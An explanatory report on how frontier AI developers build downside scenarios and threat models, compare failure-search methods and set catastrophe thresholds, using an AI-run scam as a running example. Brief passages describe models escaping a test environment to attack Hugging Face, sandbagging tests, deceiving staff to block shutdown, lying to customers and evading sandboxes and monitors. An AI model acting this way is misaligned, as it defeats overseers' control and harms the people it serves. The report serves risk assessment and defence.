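# Mapping downside scenarios in frontier AI preparedness work: how it is done and whether it reduces catastrophic risk

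## What preparedness teams do and what a downside scenario is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them employ people to work out how such a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one, and several call this work preparedness. A large part of it is writing downside scenarios, which describe sequences of events that lead from a model to severe harm. The companies use these scenarios to decide what to test, what to guard against and what to release.

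Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) includes a fraud scenario, TS.3.1. Scammers already run long cons such as "pig butchering", in which someone befriends a stranger online over weeks and then talks them into a fake investment. This work takes staff, which limits how many victims a scam centre can handle at once. In Meta's scenario, AI does much of the work. It can pick the victims, invent the personas, write the messages, maintain the relationships across several platforms and move the money, at significantly lower cost or in significantly less time than would be possible without frontier AI. The catastrophic outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

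Meta also gives examples of the enabling capabilities a model would need for the scenario to work. It would have to create and manage tens of thousands of realistic social-media and financial accounts while getting past verification systems. It would also have to launder funds through chains of crypto wallets, payment accounts and bank accounts while adapting to anti-money-laundering controls. The entry includes no date or probability. Meta publishes only an outline, withholding the individual steps because it is still working out how to balance transparency against security.

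### The vocabulary

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. In the fraud case, the hazard is a model that can hold thousands of convincing conversations and handle money. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the scenarios on a list do not overlap, their total expected yearly harm is the sum of *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the yearly probability of scenario *i* and *sᵢ* is the harm it would do. A yearly 1-in-10 chance of killing 100 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 both come to ten expected deaths a year.

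Preparedness teams work on rare, enormous harms and leave likelier, smaller ones to other staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives a probability for any scenario in its framework, so the probabilities remain mostly a matter of judgement.

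A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and what would stop it. For TS.3.1, it would cover the scam centre, the steps from fake account to emptied bank account, and the points where a platform or a bank could stop the scam. Companies also use the term when the AI model itself is the source of harm. OpenAI plans separately for a malicious user who exploits a model and for a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes harm on its own. Usage varies a little. Meta calls the exercise threat modelling and its product a threat scenario, while OpenAI keeps one threat model per area of risk and derives its thresholds from it.

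A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This help is measured as uplift, the difference between what the novice can do with the model and what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Meta ties its thresholds directly to its list of scenarios. A model is at Meta's "high" level if releasing it could substantially contribute to any scenario on the list, so a scenario missing from the list cannot cause a model to cross the threshold.

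Safeguards are measures that make a scenario less likely or less harmful, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or restricting who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Meta usually estimates it by running another threat-modelling exercise to assess how much the protected model would still contribute to the scenario.

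### Forecasts, tests and response plans

A downside scenario describes how a harm could follow if a model had certain abilities and somebody used it in a certain way. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is by some date, and events can prove it wrong. Meta deliberately includes outcomes that its present models could not cause. This is useful because experts disagree a good deal about how fast AI abilities will grow, as Meta acknowledges, and people who disagree about dates can still agree that a causal pathway is sound. Companies use forecasts later, to decide how soon they need a safeguard that takes a long time to build.

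A capability test measures what a model can do under set conditions. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover the acquisition of sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to release. A good score shows that a model could help with a stage, but not that an attack would succeed, since a real attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the luck not to get caught. A poor score is only weak evidence that a model couldn't help, because better tools and prompting may later get more out of it. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers use the scenario to decide which stages are worth measuring.

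An incident-response plan sets out who acts once something has gone wrong, and what they do first. Meta runs incident response as a separate company-wide programme. OpenAI once tied it more closely to preparedness work. Its 2023 framework called for safety drills at least yearly so that staff could rehearse for foreseeable emergencies. In the 2025 version, the company "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. A company could be good at finding holes in its safeguards and still have little practice in deciding what to do when one fails.

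### Where the work came from

In October 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, in an update for the British government's upcoming AI safety summit. The team was meant to combine capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its failures. Its first four risk areas were persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running.

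OpenAI also asked the public for scenarios through a Preparedness Challenge, offering $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of entries and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the potential damage. Winning entries described scenarios that included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, causing plane crashes using radio frequencies, and interfering with patients' medication doses. Another winning entry was about identifying targets for blackmail and scams, and automated victim targeting is now part of Meta's TS.3.1. About 70% of entrants stressed some form of persuasion, such as radicalisation or political influence. That figure reflects what people interested in AI were worried about at the time and is not an estimate of where the danger lay.

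The challenge was part of a workstream on "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet listed. OpenAI (2023) described this workstream in the first Preparedness Framework, a "beta" version dated December 18, 2023, and acknowledged that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The company rated each of four categories (cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) from low to critical, both before and after safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or below. The Preparedness team was to run the evaluations, watch for misuse, forecast changes in risk, argue for new categories, and send a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board.

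In the April 2025 version, OpenAI cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that persuasion did not meet the new criteria for inclusion. Several less mature concerns, including nuclear risk and models that deliberately underperform in tests, became "research categories". OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, which had not affected its decisions.

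In 2023, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for watching for unknown unknowns. The 2025 framework assigns duties to an advisory group, the leadership and a board committee, but it does not mention a Preparedness team. The right to request an urgent review, which belonged to that team in 2023, now belongs to an unspecified "we".

OpenAI has since added a companion document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. By August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

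The other large developers have similar documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines conditions including "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a commentary by an OpenAI employee, quotes a share-offering document in which Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" that definition. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around what the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Meta's document, previously titled the Frontier AI Framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain the ability.

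### The staff and what they produce

OpenAI's undated job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* gives the clearest public picture of the person who writes the scenarios. The threat modeler forecasts risks and maintains threat models for every area of misuse, as well as for loss of control, self-improvement and other ways a model might go wrong on its own. OpenAI calls the role a "central node" between technical, governance and policy staff. The threat modeler works with evaluators to make sure the tests cover the severe harms in the threat models, and with the biology and cybersecurity leads to estimate how much risk would remain after a planned safeguard. They also explain to the rest of the company why and when an expensive safeguard is worth having, so a scenario they cannot defend to a product team is unlikely to have much effect.

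The evaluators turn threat models into measurements. At OpenAI these are mostly automated tests that staff can repeat for each new model, with occasional "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or red teaming by human experts. Domain specialists know how attacks in their field work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, another undated listing, describes a specialist who builds defences, from prevention and monitoring to enforcement, and consults the threat modelers about how attackers are likely to behave. Meta brings outside experts into its threat-modelling workshops where it finds them relevant. It says the work has to include government officials for some catastrophic risks, because they have the specific knowledge a proper assessment needs.

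At OpenAI the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group approves the threat models, then reads a Capabilities Report, which collects the test results, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the identified ways the harm could happen and the safeguards against each, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assesses the residual risk. Scenarios get their most concrete use in this second report, because it shows which pathways have no listed safeguards.

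The group can only recommend. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group's participation. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so only the board, which can reverse a decision, can check the leadership. Meta concentrates authority further. Its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level before safeguards, and either can approve the release afterwards. Meta has committed to publishing a preparedness report on each new frontier model, giving the reasons for its decision and explaining what it has redacted where it safely can.

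### The dispute over OpenAI's team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that the company was streamlining before listing on the stock market. Only weeks before the team was disbanded, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, would stay at OpenAI and work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The article also lists three earlier teams with work relevant to long-term risk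 that OpenAI had dissolved since 2024: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson repeated the denial to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On August 18, The Next Web put the denial at the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

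The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that separate people are now responsible for separate subjects. They disagree about whether there is still a unit called Preparedness that oversees or includes those people, and OpenAI named no successor to Scandinaro in its statement. The job listings describe the team in the present tense but are undated, so they don't show whether it still exists.

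For scenario work, having someone responsible for the scenarios that cross subjects matters more than what the unit is called. The three areas in OpenAI's statement are the three tracked categories of its 2025 framework, which also contains a scenario that spans more than one of them. A model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the company's sandboxes and monitors, and OpenAI warns that this could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all the other risks. A cybersecurity lead and whoever handles self-improvement might each reasonably regard that as the other's problem. According to OpenAI, all three areas report up to Jain, who presumably has many other duties. The threat modeler's job, as the listing describes it, was to take the "holistic" view full time, and OpenAI has not said publicly who does that now.

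Later announcements from OpenAI show that the procedures are still in use but don't make clear who runs them. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, reports that OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to its Astra model and judged it the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from a secure environment on its premises.

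## How failure modes are found

A failure mode is a particular way something can go wrong. Preparedness teams first collect failure modes, then build downside scenarios from the ones that look bad enough. If a team doesn't think of a failure mode, nobody writes a test for it, and safeguards can stop it only by luck.

### What goes into the search

To find failure modes, Meta draws on literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. For each new model, staff also write down what they expect it to be able to do and how the company plans to release it, then choose a "reference class" of comparable models. They track the new model against that class throughout development, and an unexpected result can prompt further tests.

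The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers also use forecasts, expert surveys, histories of similar technologies, and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Some also study how people use a model after its release. An analyst can start from a disaster and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from something a model can do and ask what harm could follow. The Forum says good threat modelling usually does both.

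Incidents are the best evidence that a failure can happen, but they can also narrow the search. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes an earlier study of people who lived on flood plains. The worst flood they had recently seen seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. A company that built its list only from past AI incidents would have the same problem, because the catastrophes it wants to prevent are much larger than any on record.

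The search produces a list of candidate outcomes and scenarios, some still rough. One of Meta's candidates is "physical autonomy", in which AI controls machinery such as swarms of commercial drones and uses it to kill people or destroy infrastructure. Meta has written a sample scenario for it but considers the available tests too immature to include it fully in the framework.

### The methods, applied to a scam

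Older industries have many ways of searching for failures. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, collected more than 100 techniques from the international standard IEC 31010 and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped those that cover only business risks, neglect rare events or deal with routine human tasks, along with many that engineers had developed for hardware. They preferred techniques that can handle complicated interactions and combine different people's views. Of the ten they selected, three are for finding risks, five for analysing them and two for deciding whether they are acceptable. The ten do not include fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis, although other researchers have tried both on AI.

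A small version of Meta's fraud scenario shows how the methods differ. A scam centre opens thousands of accounts with an AI company and uses the company's model to befriend strangers and persuade them to hand over their savings. The company's monitoring system can suspend accounts.

Scenario analysis works forwards from a few trends that could go different ways ("driving forces"). The team combines them and writes a short story for each combination. For the scam, one driving force might be whether criminals can run a capable model on their own computers or have to use a company's service. Another might be whether banks check new customers strictly or loosely, which makes four possible futures. If the criminals have their own model, the company's monitoring is no help and the banks have to stop the scam. If the criminals need the company's service and the banks are strict, the criminals' main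 difficulty becomes finding real people who will lend out their bank accounts. The team might then add a failure mode it had missed, in which the model recruits those people. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true. The method also gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the results depend heavily on who takes part.

A fishbone diagram works backwards from the harm. The harm goes at the head of the fish, and each bone is a category of cause, such as people, equipment or procedures. The team then keeps asking why. If nobody noticed a scam, for example, the first answer might be that the reviewers saw nothing alarming, and the next that each reviewer looked at one account at a time while the scam centre had spread its work over thousands. The method is quick, but a team that leaves out a category will probably miss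 the causes in it. The diagram also can't show causes that reinforce each other, such as scam profits that pay for more accounts.

A fault tree adds logic to the backward search, showing which causes are enough on their own and which have to occur together. Suppose the scam needs many accounts (*A*), convincing conversations (*B*) and a way to move the money, which could be cryptocurrency (*C₁*), borrowed bank accounts (*C₂*) or gift cards (*C₃*). It succeeds if:

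*A* and *B* and (*C₁* or *C₂* or *C₃*)

Three minimal combinations satisfy this, and each is a candidate scenario. Blocking gift cards removes one, while blocking the mass creation of accounts removes all three. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risks, because the trees treat each event as either happening or not, and causes as linear chains.

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories that should cover everything without overlapping. The empty categories are often the useful ones, because they show where the team has yet to think of a scenario. One common scheme divides AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks, which come from competition and other social forces. The scam centre is an example of misuse. Under accidents, the team might think of a sales agent that learns to lie to lonely customers because lying brings in money, although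 nobody meant it to be dishonest. Under structural risks, companies might weaken their identity checks one after another because customers prefer whichever rival has the quickest sign-up.

Koessler and Schuett describe an example from Google DeepMind, where researchers sorted existing accident scenarios into a grid by the technical source of a model's misalignment and the path to catastrophe. Two of the three boxes for catastrophes that arise from several AI systems interacting were empty. Good taxonomies take a lot of work, though, and another from Google DeepMind, on the risks of language models, had 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping at least two taxonomies of catastrophic risks, because a single one will probably miss something important.

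Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a process step by step. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals use it. A team from several professions draws the process as a flowchart and lists what could fail at each step, with the causes and effects. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and recommends fixes. In the scam, the steps might be sign-up, conversation, review and suspension. At sign-up, the identity check might accept a forged passport. If the team scores this failure 6 for severity, 8 for probability and 7 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number is 336 out of a possible 1,000.

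Shebl and colleagues point out that the arithmetic is questionable because the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If two failures are equally hard to detect, one with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8 gets the same priority number as one with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3, although a preparedness team would care far more about the more severe one.

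System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts has failed. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, then diagram who controls what and what information they get back. They then check whether each control action could be unsafe because it is missing when needed, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or too short.

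In the scam, the main control action is suspending an account. The monitoring system might not suspend a scammer at all, or it might suspend a bank's fraud researchers by mistake. It might suspend the scammer only after the victim has sent the money, or lift the suspension after a day. The team then looks for reasons these failures could happen. One is that the monitoring system judges each account separately, and each account looks harmless. The scam then works even though the monitoring system and the reviewers have done exactly what the company specified.

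Koessler and Schuett expect STPA to be most helpful for keeping a dangerous model under control. The system being analyzed would include the model, the hardware and software that train it, and the staff. A shutdown might fail, for example, because the model has deceived the people responsible for shutting it down. The inventors of STPA claim that it finds more causes than other methods do, but critics think it may just find different ones. STPA also takes a long time to learn. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow-tie diagram, which puts a harmful event in the middle, its causes and the preventive safeguards on the left, and its consequences and the responses on the right. A company could then use STPA on the problems that turn out to be complicated.

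### Meta's workshops and OpenAI's challenge

Meta mostly works backwards from outcomes. Staff first decide which catastrophic outcomes the company must try to prevent, then look for causal pathways to each one and list the abilities and tendencies a model would need. Meta starts with outcomes on the grounds that they change less over time than the abilities of any particular model.

Meta holds threat-modelling exercises periodically, and when a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a scenario or has new capabilities. Experts meet in workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios. If they find any, staff design tests for them, with outside help where relevant. For fraud, the experts also study how scams work today and look for the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, such as the number of conversations a scam centre's staff can keep going. This is a sensible way to search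 because it starts with existing criminals and what limits them. Meta says the exact format varies, and it sets no minimum for how many experts attend or how long they search.

In its 2023 Preparedness Challenge, OpenAI asked the public to suggest risks that were unusual but still plausible, and it received entries in half a dozen languages. The best entries came with proofs of concept and explained what AI added compared with doing the same thing without it. That comparison helps separate new dangers from crimes that people can already commit. Winning topics included reverse-engineering classified information, blocking people's access to medical care, and running ransomware attacks on a larger scale.

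OpenAI said the challenge had revealed new types of risk. But it was about misuse, so entrants had little reason to write about accidents or models acting on their own. Most entrants also stressed persuasion, so there were probably fewer new ideas than one would expect from hundreds of entries.

### How much the lists miss

Researchers can measure how well people notice gaps in a list only if they know what is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used the example of a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw only three of the main branches, plus the "other" branch. The researchers told everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover all possibilities, then asked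 how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch.

The first shortened tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the second left out the battery, fuel and engine. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "other". Slovic and colleagues report that this did not happen, and they also describe a repeat of the study with professional mechanics.

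| Group that saw a shortened tree | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, first tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students, second tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics, first tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the first tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. But they still overlooked more than half of it, and there were only 16 of them.

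In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore make the total risk look smaller, even when it includes an "other" box. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the effect and found good evidence for availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come easily to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the effect worse. This matters for AI companies because decision-makers often read lists that somebody else wrote, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does when it approves threat models.

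Different teams can list different failures for the same process. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams separately carry out the same FMEA at two hospitals in one English NHS trust. Both examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into five similar main steps. Each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that the two teams would have fixed different things first. Shebl concluded that FMEA was reliable for mapping the process but not for identifying or scoring failures, because the results depended heavily on who was on the team.

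Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported kind of failure, which neither team had listed. The sample is small, and hospital staff don't report everything that goes wrong. Still, these were professionals describing a routine process in their own hospitals, whereas a preparedness team has to describe catastrophes that nobody has seen.

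Rare failures may be especially easy to leave out when time is short. In *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, radiotherapy groups with little time for discussion mainly listed common failures from routine practice.

Experts also repeatedly overlook some kinds of failure, and Slovic and colleagues collected examples. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly damage has gone up as a result. A preparedness team could use such cases as prompts. With the levees in mind, for instance, it could ask what scammers would do once the company started suspending their accounts, and whether banks would relax their own checks because they trusted the company's.

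### What teams can do about the gaps

One remedy is to have several teams search separately. Together, the two hospital teams found 83 different failures, compared with 50 each. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the same calculation gives:

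*N* ≈ (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

That would leave about 64 failures that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, as both teams did with omitted doses. A second team from the same AI company would therefore help less than a team of outsiders with a different background. Koessler and Schuett recommend using several methods and a variety of people for new and complex problems.

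Companies can also test a model without a particular scenario in mind. Testers who explore freely may find an ability or a habit that nobody had listed. Monitoring after release can do the same, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as a way to uncover less obvious sources of extreme risk, but the harm may occur before anyone discovers its source. Meta compares each model with its reference class at an earlier stage, and a surprising score can stand out even if no scenario predicted it.

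For loss of control, Meta lists the ways people keep control of a model and asks how each could fail. It thinks many catastrophes are not reasonably foreseeable, so it doesn't try to list them all. Meta found that many pathways to disaster involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so protecting those could prevent a catastrophe that nobody has described. It currently concentrates on two of them, understanding a model before deployment and overseeing it in operation.

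This approach works only if the mechanisms don't all fail together. Slovic and colleagues describe a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An AI company that used one model to monitor another could have a similar problem if both models had the same weakness.

A team can also make an explicit allowance for what it has missed. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". An admission like this needs a number or a rule to affect a decision. The number could be an estimate of the share *c* of total risk that the listed scenarios account for. The total risk is then the listed risk divided by *c*. In the hospital study, 13 of the 22 incidents were of listed types. If all the incidents were equally harmful, *c*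 would be about 0.59 and the total risk about 1.7 times the listed risk. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate *c*, and the car experiment suggests that they would guess too high.

Meta has something close to a rule for dangers that aren't on its list of threat scenarios. It rates a model "critical", its top risk level, if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta says this includes novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it can't adequately describe or put limits on. But the rule still refers to carrying out a threat scenario, so it is unclear whether an unlisted danger would trigger it.

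## Which scenarios are kept and which are left out

A wide search can produce far more candidate scenarios than a company can work on. For each one it keeps, staff have to maintain a threat model, build tests, run them on new models and prepare safeguards. OpenAI and Meta publish the criteria they use to shorten the list.

### The criteria

OpenAI tests its models most closely in what it calls tracked categories. Since April 2025, a capability has had to create a risk that meets five criteria to become one:

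- The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm. A general unease about powerful AI doesn't qualify.
- It must be measurable. OpenAI has to be able to find or build tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. A danger that nobody can test for stays out, however large it might be.
- It must be severe enough to meet the company's definition of severe harm. This excludes most accidents and crimes.
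- It must be net new. People must be unable to bring about the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This excludes crimes for which AI is merely convenient.
- It must be instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it. This excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could still correct.

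OpenAI based its criteria partly on an earlier version of Meta's. Meta's four current criteria are the same as OpenAI's, except that they omit "measurable" and replace "severe" with "catastrophic". Omitting "measurable" makes less difference than it appears to, because Meta considers a risk plausible only if the company can define at least one scenario that it can simulate. A danger that Meta can't test is therefore also hard to include.

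A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to reach the list, so errors compound. If each criterion wrongly excluded one serious risk in ten, and the errors were independent, only about 59% (0.9⁵) of serious risks would be listed.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk that failed the "measurable" criterion. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, but in 2025 it moved both out of its tracked categories. It argued that the key knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. Meta relies on the second argument, regarding access to materials, rather than expert information, as the main obstacle to building a bomb, and lists nuclear risk as "emerging".

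OpenAI still works on the risks it moves to its research categories, and some already affect its decisions. For example, if a model deliberately underperforms in tests, testers must work around this or assume a cautious upper limit for what it can do. The criteria may soon change. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

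### How large a catastrophe has to be

The companies' definitions of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) quantified only economic damage. OpenAI added a casualty figure in 2025, then used much lower figures in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The Frontier Model Forum gives a rough figure for the industry and compares it with the British government's.

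| Definition | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths from one incident | $1 billion from one incident |
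| Meta, 2026 | "Large scale", with no number | No number |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |

A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under OpenAI's 2026 document but fall far below the threshold in its 2025 one. OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently because one is written to comply with particular laws and the other reflects its own practice. It also gives 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage as examples of what the 2026 document covers, so smaller harms may also be in scope.

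What counts as "one incident" matters as much as the numbers. If a scam centre used a model to take $2,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $2 billion, twice the 2026 figure. OpenAI's definition doesn't make clear whether this would be one incident or a million small ones.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI has put persuasion on its list of risk areas, taken it off, and brought it back under another name. Persuasion was one of the first four areas OpenAI named in October 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

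The December 2023 framework gave an economic reason for worrying about persuasion. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI rated a model "low" if it was about as persuasive as a poor article and "medium" if it matched a typical opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A "high" model would be as persuasive as someone who can change a country's course, and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

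OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion when it dropped that category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That was one level below "high", where persuasion could have blocked a release, but "medium" was a wide level and there is no sign that the models were close to the top of it.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the new criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. It didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. "Severe" seems most likely, because the company mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. Propaganda could swing an election without killing anyone or causing measurable economic damage. It also tends to work over months, so it may fail "instantaneous or irremediable" as well.

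In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would replace the tests with its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

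Outside experts disagreed about the change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An unnamed safety researcher defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than a weapons attack. He has a point about the ambivalence, because persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention a study in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

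Meta's list suggests that the criteria didn't require OpenAI to drop persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI included scams and social engineering under persuasion. Meta uses nearly the same criteria and keeps large-scale fraud as a threat scenario under cybersecurity. That scenario depends on a model that can win strangers' trust over weeks. Meta presumably counts the harm as irremediable because laundered money is hard to recover. A company can thus keep or drop much the same ability depending on which harm it links to that ability, and financial losses are easier to measure than changes in how people vote.

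In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, along with cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to manipulate the public. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework as an explanation of how its practices line up with new legal requirements, and the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. OpenAI did not say that it had changed its mind about the danger of persuasion.

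OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than the other three categories. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three and divides each into three tiers of model ability. Manipulation has no tiers or estimates, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before release, which is close to what it said in 2025. The law changed what OpenAI has to write about, but so far it has had little visible effect on what the company measures.

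The Model Spec has meanwhile become more relevant to manipulation. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency, which means helping users make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

### Loss of control as a list of broken controls

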